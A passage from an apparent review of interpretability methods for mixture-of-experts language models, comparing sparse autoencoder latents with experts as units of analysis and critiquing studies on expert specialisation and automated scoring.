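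A dictionary seems to need many latents to be complete but few to be atomic, so Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to avoid choosing a single size. They order the latents and train the first few hundred or thousand to work as a dictionary by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If $M$ is the list of group sizes, the reconstruction loss is

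$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert y - \hat{y}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. This makes absorption more costly. If "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not, the smallest group can't rely on the "short" latent, and it reconstructs the word better if "starts with S" is active.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard and nested autoencoders on a toy model with a hierarchy of features. The standard autoencoder absorbed the general features into the specific ones, while the nested one recovered them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B, where nested dictionaries had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs and reconstructed the activations competitively.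 It adds that nesting doesn't fully resolve these problems. The researcher also has to choose the group sizes, so a nested dictionary offers several levels of detail without showing which the model uses.

### Different seeds, different latents

A canonical set of units would also be unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested for uniqueness by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same activations, in the same order, from a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M.

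The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers had to match them. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximise the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time.

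By this test, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher with one autoencoder will therefore miss some readable latents that another run would have found.

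More training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries, which helps explain why they found more than 90% of latents shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, with 16,384 latents each, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a latent from one autoencoder as reappearing in another if the other had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the GPT-2 study used smaller dictionaries, the models and layers differed, and it compared only decoder directions, which is an easier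 test to pass.

The share of stable latents depended on the type of autoencoder. The JumpReLU type in the table learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and the hierarchical TopK type uses one dictionary trained to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
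| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. They were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned surface features such as word fragments and punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones from the reconstruction, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens.

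Many unstable latents, which appear under some training seeds but not others, may be different ways of describing the same region of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, many different pairs of axes can describe that plane, and each seed may lead to a different pair. In a synthetic test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

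In GPT-2, the unstable latents from two runs spanned roughly the same region. That region's effective dimension was about 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the latents of two runs can span the same region much more easily when it is that large than when it is a plane. The result therefore supports the explanation but doesn't establish that it accounts for most unstable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a better dictionary. They pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard autoencoder and contained many more stable latents. However, the method requires training several autoencoders per layer, which would take a lot of compute for a model as large as Qwen3.

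Zhuo and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with over a million latents for Qwen3, so the latents they found probably depend considerably on the random seed. They can't measure this dependence because they trained only one autoencoder per layer. Their descriptions of whole experts may be more stable than the individual latents, since each description draws on up to 2,000 of them. If a second dictionary divided Java code differently, the new latents would probably still trace back to the same expert, but confirming this would require training that dictionary.

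### The number of experts

Layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and the dictionary for its output has $2^{20}$ latents, or 8,192 for each expert. This ratio depends on the size of the dictionary. With 131,072 latents, it would be 1,024 for the same model.

The work is also divided unevenly within a layer, so "one expert" does not correspond to a fixed level of detail. On average, an expert at layer 30 is a main driver of 9,170 latents, which is more than 8,192 because latents with two main drivers count twice. One expert drives only 224, while the ten with the most drive about 23,600 each.

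A researcher can group experts for a coarser description, or look at the neurons inside them for a finer one, but can't change the number of experts in the same model to 256. The developer could have chosen 256, but the number is chosen mainly for efficiency and has no obvious connection with how many distinct jobs a layer does.

The expert partition is arguably still less arbitrary than a dictionary, even if the number of experts was chosen for convenience. Two dictionaries of different sizes describe the same model, and nothing in the model's computation favours either. But changing the number of experts produces a different model, with different weights and behaviour. Once training is over, every researcher who examines the model finds the same 128 experts. The partition also affected training, because the router determined which tokens each expert learned from.

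One argument against using experts as units is that the boundaries between them, though real, can be in uninformative places. The developer chooses the number of experts, how many run and how strongly training pushes the model to use them evenly, and a random seed sets the starting weights. If another seed would have put Java together with geometry, finding a Java expert in this model is little evidence of how language models in general organise knowledge. On this view, analysing experts still depends on an arbitrary choice, which the developer made when training the model.

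Which argument matters more depends on the question. A model's experts can be used to edit or monitor that model even if another training run would have produced different ones. But the claim that models generally separate Java from front-end web code needs evidence that the separation recurs across models.

Training the same MoE model with several seeds and matching its experts across runs, as Paulo and Belrose did for latents, would test whether the experts reproduce. Zhuo and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues, and Olson and colleagues all analysed finished models, so their results can't show whether experts reproduce or whether one expert splits into several as the number of experts grows. MoWE's two training runs ended with almost the same cross-entropy, but this doesn't establish that their experts match, because models can predict equally well while dividing the work differently.

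Toy models give some indirect evidence. Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, which they either kept together in a dense model or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features, so there was less superposition. Features in different experts didn't interfere with each other. This suggests that a finer partition can make the parts cleaner, but it doesn't show that the experts in a larger set subdivide the jobs of those in a smaller one. Chaudhari and colleagues also report that experts organised around coherent combinations of features when initialised appropriately, which is some reason to expect the division of work to depend on the starting weights.

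### Sets of active experts

The router never runs one expert alone in Qwen3. It picks 8 of 128, and there are

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

ways to do so, or about 1.4 trillion. If the set of active experts is the unit, the layer has far more possible units than any dictionary has latents. Sets of latents are more numerous still. Identifying one set of eight experts takes about 40 yes-or-no answers, while identifying 100 active latents out of $2^{20}$ takes up to about 1,475.

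One reason to prefer the set is that an expert's effect on the next word depends partly on what the other seven have written.

Within the layer, the experts interact only through the router. Their eight weighted outputs are enough to calculate the layer's output.

There are also too many possible sets to describe in practice. Zhuo and colleagues computed their statistics on 1.5 billion tokens, and there are about 950 times as many possible sets. Some sets probably recur often, but most can't occur even once in a sample of that size, and a researcher can't describe a unit without examples of it.

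Zhuo and colleagues' results also suggest that the full set is larger than necessary. At layer 30, 62.1% of latents have exactly one main driver among the experts, 23.0% have two, and about 1.3% have three or more. The latents without a main driver are the best candidates for features that belong to a larger group.

Work on sparse autoencoders with their own experts helps explain why a model would benefit from running several experts at once. The Switch SAE runs only one expert on each vector, so it had to store some latents more than once. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, let several experts run and also changed how the encoder weights its features. Together, these changes reduced redundancy by 99% and reconstruction error by 24% compared with earlier autoencoders with experts. These experts are parts of a dictionary, but the same reasoning applies to those in a language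 model. If an expert for Java and an expert for punctuation can run on the same token, neither has to learn the other's function.

If the experts in Qwen3 work this way, a set of eight, like the blue square, is a combination of simpler units. Describing every set separately would then repeat the problem Leask and colleagues found in large dictionaries, with far more combinations to describe.

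## Whether a whole expert has a single job

Text contains far more than 128 kinds of material, so in a layer with 128 experts, like those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has to handle several kinds. A short label can describe an expert if the kinds it handles are related, but if they are unrelated, the expert is polysemantic, as many neurons are.

Researchers have disagreed for years about what experts in ordinary MoE models specialise in. Some reported experts that specialise in broad subjects such as code or biology, while others concluded that routing mostly follows syntax or token identity. The developers of Mixtral, an MoE model from Mistral, saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that ran on it. Most of this work counted how often each expert ran on texts that people had already sorted by subject. Zhuo and colleagues object that researchers can use such counts to test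 only the categories they started with, and that the counts show when the router selected an expert but not how much the expert contributed.

Three studies from 2026 use other measurements and give different answers. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are narrow task specialists. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that an expert covers a collection of unrelated features. Zhuo and colleagues find that each expert drives its own set of latents, and that many of these sets are mostly about one subject.

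### Labelling experts by their strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token. They also labelled every expert in three layers each of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They split about two million tokens of text into 32-token passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 on which its weighted output vector was longest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label from 20 of these. It then judged whether the label fitted the marked tokens in 20 other passages, without being told the answers. Ten of these came from the rest of the 40, and ten were passages on which other experts in the layer were active.

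Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. ERNIE's scores were lower and more variable. Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3's sparser routing, which runs about 6% of its experts on each token, compared with about 9% in ERNIE.

Some labels are very specific. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to Iranian administrative geography, the sequence of province, county and district. An expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language used for mathematics. Experts like the second one led Herbst and colleagues to describe experts as task specialists, because the operation an expert performs matters more than the subject of the text. They also suggest a loose progression through the layers, from joining word fragments to syntax, then subject knowledge, then formatting.

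The scores are weaker evidence of a single job than they seem. With ten positive and ten negative passages, a judge that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.67. The positive passages all come from the expert's 40 strongest, so the test doesn't show whether a label fits the expert's weaker activity. The labelling prompt also requires one hypothesis of 3 to 12 words that captures what the examples have in common. If an expert had two unrelated jobs and produced much longer vectors for one of them, the procedure would probably label it with that job, and the label would score well.

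One of the failures was expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE. In 11 of the 20 passages, it predicted the "e" after the "i" in "i.e.", and Gemini labelled it as an expert for common abbreviations. But it also continued "j" with "ungle", "An" with "swers" and a drive letter with the colon of a file path. The label fitted only 3 of the 10 positive passages, for an F1 of 0.46. One could say that this expert has several jobs, or that it has the single job of finishing anything that begins with a letter or two. The number of jobs an expert has therefore depends partly on how abstract a description one accepts.

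### The trigger-and-target test

A label can describe where an expert is active without showing that the expert affects the model's prediction there. To test for that effect, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write new sentences from the label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". For an expert labelled as handling role-playing games, one prompt ends "add your Strength", and the target is "modifier".

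The test covered ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert. For each sentence, all 64 experts in the layer were ranked by direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much each one raised the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert came first or among the top eight. As a control, the same experts were run on sentences written for other experts in the layer, and in 80% of those cases the router didn't select the expert.

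The top-eight result mostly shows that the expert ran. Only eight experts run per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that raises the target's score is automatically among the top eight. Ranking first is much harder. The control figure is close to chance, since an average expert in OLMoE is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. This makes the expert's regular selection on matched sentences meaningful.

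The test therefore supports the claim that these experts do what their labels describe. It can't show that they do nothing else, because every test sentence is based on the label. An expert that handled both geometry and cookery would pass if it were labelled a geometry expert. The test also estimates the expert's direct effect from one run of the model, without switching anything off.

### Specialisation at several cluster sizes

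Herbst and colleagues also wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into $k$ clusters, using the vectors with which the model scores each possible next token. With $k=1000$, one cluster contains economic terms. With $k=5000$, there is a cluster just for bees and honey. For each expert they computed $P$, the share of its tokens in each cluster, and compared it with the layer's average, $Q$:

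$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score $S$ is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two don't overlap. The paper subtracts from $S$ the score that an unspecialised expert would get by chance from the same number of tokens.

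The score is calculated twice for each expert, once for the tokens the router sends to it and once for the tokens its output promotes. Three experts are examples of how the two scores can differ.

| OLMoE expert | Label, in brief | Routed tokens, $k=10$ | Routed tokens, $k=5000$ | Promoted tokens, $k=10$ | Promoted tokens, $k=5000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
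| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Names from non-Western cultures | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promotes a narrow set. Across OLMoE's late layers, the score for promoted tokens is also much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that late experts perform precise operations rather than cover broad subjects.

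A score that rises with $k$ is good evidence against broad subject experts, but an expert with many unrelated narrow jobs would show the same pattern. Suppose each of 10 broad clusters divides into 500 small ones, and the layer uses them all equally. If an expert promotes tokens from ten small clusters, one in each broad cluster, its score is 0 at $k=10$ and about 0.99 at $k=5000$, even though its ten topics have nothing in common. If each small cluster lies inside a larger one, a finer grouping also cannot lower the score, apart from the correction for chance. Some rise with $k$ is therefore expected for any expert that differs from the average.

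### Explaining the router's choices with latents

Lasy and colleagues start from the mismatch between the number of experts and the number of fine-grained topics, which they call micro-domains. They compare two hypotheses. If experts specialise by domain, the router sends similar micro-domains to the same expert, so one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under what they call superposed specialisation, an expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains.

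They give two reasons to expect unrelated micro-domains to share an expert. First, topics that rarely occur together can use the same weights with little interference, just as sparse features can share a neuron. Second, MoE training commonly includes load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject's tokens over many experts. The second argument looks weak for OLMoE, because its batches had four million tokens, enough for thousands of documents on different subjects.

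To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed to know which latents lead the router to choose each expert. They used sparse autoencoders that read the residual stream before a layer, so the latents describe the router's input rather than the experts' output. Their main model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and runs 4 of them for each token.

They first checked that the latents predict routing. For each expert, they trained a classifier on a million tokens to predict from the active latents whether that expert would run. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.730, compared with 0.296 for a table of which tokens usually go to which expert and 0.586 for classifiers given an equal number of the strongest residual stream entries. The advantage held at four of five layers. The exception was layer 16, where the latent classifiers scored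 0.439 and the residual stream classifiers 0.559. That layer's autoencoder also had the largest reconstruction error.

To find the latents that matter most for a given expert, Lasy and colleagues define a routing margin. For expert $i$, let $h_i$ be its router score and $\tau_i$ the fourth-highest score among the other experts. The margin

$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

is positive when the expert runs. They then use the gradient of the margin to estimate how much it would fall without a particular latent. If the margin is 0.2 and a latent contributes 0.5, removing the latent would bring the margin to about −0.3 and the expert wouldn't run. They favour latents that support the expert more on tokens where it runs than on tokens where it doesn't.

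A language model described the top 20 latents for each expert, and the descriptions were grouped by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single domain should have all 20 latents in one cluster. On average, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

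These experts clearly cover more than one subject, though they are less mixed than chance would produce. But one cluster out of 50 is a very strict standard for a specialised expert, because each expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on an eighth of all tokens on average, which is probably too much text for a topic that narrow. An expert for code could easily have latents in separate clusters for programming languages, file paths and error messages. The average doesn't show how many of the 11 clusters are related in this way, although the examples suggest that some aren't.

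Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources such as GitHub, legal texts and scientific papers. For each source, most experts received it at or below its share of the whole text. A few experts received some sources well above their share, but nothing suggested that each source had its own experts.

### How well RouterInterp's descriptions work

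RouterInterp turns the latents into a written description. For each of an expert's top 45 latents, it collects passages where the latent was active and the expert ran, and others where the latent was active but the expert didn't run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reads all of them and writes one description, with instructions to keep distinct cases separate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, of which 15 contain tokens that went to the expert. The average F1 scores were:

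| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's descriptions score about 65% higher than the token lists and 28% higher than the labels of whole experts. An earlier abstract of *RouterInterp* gave a gain of 77% over previous methods. The descriptions score 18% higher than the best alternatives, in which a language model summarises either pairs of adjacent tokens or whole passages on which the expert ran. This is a fairer estimate of what the latents add.

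These scores come from a much harder test than those of Herbst and colleagues. Only 15 in 100 passages are positives, so always answering yes scores 0.26, compared with 0.67 on their test. The judge also rejects passages that match the description only loosely, and the positives are ordinary passages instead of the strongest ones. On this test, 19% of the OLMoE labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero.

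Part of RouterInterp's advantage may come from its longer descriptions, since a label of up to 12 words can't list dozens of patterns. The descriptions grow roughly in proportion to the number of latents, and going from 25 to 45 latents adds about 90 tokens for a gain of about 0.03. They are the best available, but they leave much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, their precision was 0.47 and their recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages they flagged were false positives.

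Describing an expert with 45 latents also hardly treats the expert as a unit, because in practice most of the explanation comes from the latents and the expert's number only groups them.

### The latents that an expert drives

Lasy and colleagues use latents to describe what leads the router to an expert. Zhuo and colleagues use them to describe what the expert then writes. Their contribution fraction is an expert's share of a latent, averaged over the tokens where the latent is active. If a latent is active on three tokens and an expert supplies 60%, 30% and 0% of it, the fraction is 30%. An expert's dominant set consists of the latents it mainly drives, with a fraction of at least 20%.

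Between 57% and 62% of latents have exactly one main driver, depending on the layer. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert that contributes most to a latent supplies 0.512 of it on average, compared with 0.231 for the highest router weight. The two figures come from separate rankings, so the expert that contributes most may not have the highest weight.

Different experts mostly drive different latents. Zhuo and colleagues measured the overlap between two experts' dominant sets by dividing the number of latents in both by the number in either. At layer 30, the median overlap across all 8,128 pairs of experts was about 0.0001, and 40.5% of pairs shared no latents. Only 20 pairs had an overlap above 0.05, and in 19 of these the two experts had similar subjects, such as two experts for punctuation.

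Low overlap doesn't show that the latents in any one set belong together. To test for a shared theme, Zhuo and colleagues examined four experts in more detail, using GPT-5.5's descriptions of the latents. They checked how many of each expert's latents fit its apparent theme and compared the result with a random sample from the other 127 experts.

| Expert, layer 30 | Theme | Share of its latents | Share in the random sample |
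|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Expert 50 is the clearest example of an expert with one job in an ordinary MoE model. Its theme is narrower than code, the usual category that other studies would have tested. But these four experts are illustrations, and Zhuo and colleagues give no such figures for the other 124. The shares also count latents, not tokens or the amount of work. A dictionary that divides Java finely will have many Java latents, and a rarely active latent counts as much as a common one.

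GPT-5.5 also sorted the 128 experts into 11 groups by their labels. Computing had 28 experts, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Another 36 were in groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, language, and names and identifiers. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on code and mathematics reflects the training data, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed what that data contains.

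At least ten of the labels join subjects with no obvious connection. They include "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics", "programming string manipulation and recipes" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The labels leave out themes that didn't fit the nine-word limit, so there may be more mixed experts.

Expert 72, labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", is a counterexample to the idea that each expert has one job, in the study that otherwise provides the best evidence for specialisation. It counts as a computing expert only because the sorting step had to put each expert in one group. Lasy and colleagues' argument about interference would explain this combination, since a passage about sorting a list seldom also discusses knee exercises. The two themes might share a function, perhaps because texts on both often consist of numbered steps, but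 no one has shown that they do.

### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, look for specialisation among the neurons of all experts in a layer. They measure a neuron's importance for a domain by the total size of what it adds to the layer's output:

$$I = \sqrt{\sum_{t} (p_t\, a_t)^2}\; \lVert w \rVert_2$$

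where $t$ runs over the tokens of the domain's texts, $p_t$ is the expert's router weight, $a_t$ is the neuron's activation and $w$ is the direction in which the neuron writes. For six MoE models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, they ranked neurons this way on texts about mathematics, medicine, code and other domains, and selected the top neurons in each layer.

When the top 6.25% of neurons were selected, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Some of the overlap within a domain arises because both samples use the same experts. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed and calculated the overlap expected from choosing them at random within the expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points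 higher, so the same neurons inside each expert also tended to matter for both samples.

They then looked for experts that held more than their expected share of the neurons exclusive to one domain. In each model, 13% to 23% of experts qualified for an average domain, and they held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also tended to select these experts more often for that domain, with median rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. Dividing each neuron's score by how often its expert ran reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38, so much of the link, but not all of it, comes from how often the router uses each expert.

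An expert can be partly specialised. It can hold neurons for several domains and still have more for one of them than other experts do, and the router may send it more of that domain's text. Because the result concerns broad categories chosen in advance, it can show that an expert specialises more in code than other experts do, but not whether it handles Java or web pages.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing between pre-training checkpoints, while the ranking of experts stayed comparatively stable. An expert's importance may therefore stay about the same while what it does changes.

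### How much the answers conflict

The four studies differ in what they measure, and much of their disagreement follows from that.

| Study | Measures | Models | What an expert looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Tokens where its output is largest | OLMoE, ERNIE, Qwen3 | A specialist in a narrow task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Latents that predict when it runs | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | A collection of unrelated features |
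| Zhuo and colleagues | Latents that it mainly drives | Qwen3 | Usually one or a few themes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons important for each domain | Six models | Mixed, with a lean towards some domains |

The first three descriptions could all be correct. Suppose an expert runs on 60,000 of a million tokens. It writes a vector of length 10 on 2,000 of them, all Java code, and a vector of length 1 on the other 58,000, none of which are Java. Herbst and colleagues' method would look at the passages where the expert contributes most strongly and label it a Java expert. Zhuo and colleagues would probably agree, because its weak contributions elsewhere would seldom make up 20% of a latent. Lasy and colleagues would find that about 97% of the tokens it receives aren't Java.

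Something like this probably happens at layer 30 of Qwen3, where some of the experts that run contribute almost nothing to a given latent. An average expert in that layer runs on about 6% of tokens, and Java is unlikely to make up that much of a general text collection. Unless expert 50 runs far less often than average, most of the tokens it receives are unrelated to Java.

The prompts also contribute to the differences between the studies. Herbst and colleagues ask for a single hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues ask for distinct cases to stay separate, and Zhuo and colleagues allow several themes within nine words. The models differ too. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has a quarter as many experts as a layer of Qwen3, so each of its experts has more to cover.

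These differences resolve only part of the conflict. Expert 72 drives latents on two unrelated themes, so its mixture isn't just an effect of counting tokens on which it does little. It is therefore too strong to claim that experts in general have one describable job, even judging only by their output, or, given expert 50 and the low overlap between dominant sets, that they are arbitrary mixtures. No one has yet measured how many experts in a layer resemble expert 50 and how many resemble expert 72. Zhuo and colleagues could estimate this by judging the themes of all 128 sets.

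It is also unclear what should count as one job. Lasy and colleagues note that the router might group tokens because they mean similar things or because they need similar processing. The LaTeX expert receives a wide variety of tokens but mostly promotes closing brackets, so it looks specialised only when judged by its effect. An expert whose inputs seem to cover random topics might likewise apply one operation to all of them.

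*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* proposes looking for meaning in the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers, instead of in single experts. It splits each layer's hidden state into a part that determines routing and a part that doesn't affect it. In six MoE architectures, the part that doesn't affect routing contained surface features such as language and token identity, while the part that determines routing encoded a more abstract function that changed from layer to layer. A path might therefore have a clearer meaning than any expert on it, but there would be too many paths to label them all, as with sets of active experts.

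## Scoring experts and latents with the same test

Researchers usually score experts and latents with different tests, and the choice of test can greatly change a score, as it did for labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method. Researchers have to give both the same test to find out which are easier to describe.

### How automated scoring works

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts where the unit is active. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023. They run the model under study on a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token. A second language model, the explainer, reads passages on which the unit is strongly active and writes a short description of the unit. A scorer, also a language model, then reads the description and predicts the unit's activity on passages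 that the explainer didn't see. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations.

The unseen passages matter because an explainer can nearly always find something that a few passages have in common. Park and colleagues list expert 147,040 of a Monet model under the heading "Chemical Compounds". Of the eight strongest examples they print, five come from chemical formulas such as SO2 and CCl4, and the other three seem to come from the names of other kinds of formula, such as "Formula F2" in a passage about red algae. "Chemical compounds" and "parts of anything called a formula" both fit most of the list, and only new passages could show which description is better.

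Researchers have several ways of turning the scorer's answers into a number. In a study of how reliable these scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

| Score | What the scorer does | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Judges whether each passage activates the unit | How well the answers separate active from inactive passages |
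| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | How well the answers separate correct from incorrect markings |
| Purity | Rates how well each passage fits the description | Whether the passages that fit are those with the highest activations |

### What a fair comparison needs

Experts and latents have to come from the same site, meaning the same vector in the model. The residual stream still contains the original token, while the FFN update contains only what one layer added. A latent trained on the residual stream can therefore respond to a word itself, and such a latent is easy to describe. The explainer, scorer and text also have to be the same for both kinds of unit.

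A comparison also needs a baseline, which researchers can get by scoring each unit's passages against a description written for a different unit. If half of the text is code, for example, the description "source code" will fit the passages of many units well. A description is informative only to the extent that it scores higher than this baseline.

Random rotation tests whether the model's own coordinates are special. If a feature adds (3, 0) to a two-coordinate vector, it adds about (2.1, 2.1) after a 45-degree rotation. Rotation preserves the vectors' lengths, the angles between them and the information they contain, but the feature no longer has its own axis. If a model stores concepts along its coordinates, the rotated coordinates should be harder to describe. If the rotated coordinates score just as well, the original ones were no better than arbitrary directions.

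Finally, researchers need a rule for units that are rarely or never active. A study has to leave out dead latents because nobody can describe them, but then a dictionary with half its latents dead can get the same average score as one with twice as many working latents. The study should at least report how many units it dropped.

### MoE-X neurons on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues compared the neurons of MoE-X, their design with wide and sparse experts, with the latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text and chose 1,000 random units from each model. Llama 3.1 70B read 20 passages of 32 tokens for each unit and wrote a description of it. The same model then judged 200 new passages per unit, half of which activated the unit. These 100 passages were drawn equally from ten levels of activation strength, so a description that fitted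 only the strongest cases would score poorly. Most other tests of experts and latents penalise such descriptions less.

On this detection test, neurons in the small MoE-X model scored about as well as the latents, and those in the medium-sized model scored higher. The descriptions include "currency symbols preceding numbers", "hashtags in text" and "ordinal numbers in sentences".

The comparison varies both the site and the size of the model. The MoE-X neurons belong to one MoE layer, while the autoencoder read the residual stream after layer 8. The medium MoE-X model also uses more than four times as many parameters per token as the GPT-2 model the autoencoder was trained on, so its higher score may come from its size. An autoencoder trained on the medium MoE-X model would have been a better baseline.

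The autoencoder may also have been weak. Running GPT-2 small with it raised perplexity on web pages from 22.83 to 31.60, an increase of about 0.33 in cross-entropy. Detection scores don't reflect this increase because they test only the descriptions of existing latents. The result is reasonable evidence that neurons in a purpose-built MoE model can be as easy to describe as latents, but it doesn't show that they are easier.

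The Monet paper offers less evidence for this comparison. Park and colleagues present examples of what individual experts respond to, and they tuned a chat version of one model for use in automated interpretation. Their main comparison with autoencoders concerns the model's accuracy. On eight benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt, Google's Gemma 2 2B averaged 57.1%. With autoencoders on its feed-forward outputs it averaged 47.3%, and with autoencoders on its residual stream 33.7%. These drops are evidence against the latents' faithfulness to the model, but a latent that loses information can still be easy to describe.

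### MoWE's same-site test

Mankash and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison. They scored the output coordinates of three 19-layer models: a dense model, a standard MoE model, and MoWE, in which each expert writes to one fixed coordinate. They also trained TopK autoencoders on the same vectors, the FFN updates, in the dense model and in MoWE. Each autoencoder had 12,288 latents, with 38 active per token, matching the number of experts that run in MoWE.

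For each unit, they found the most active token in each of 1,024 new texts and ranked these tokens by activation. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a description from the top 20 and then rated how well the next 20 fitted it, from 0 to 10. The average rating divided by ten is the raw purity $r$, which is a different measure from the purity score in the table above. The shuffled floor $q$ is the same rating with a description from another unit in the same layer. They combine the two as

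$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

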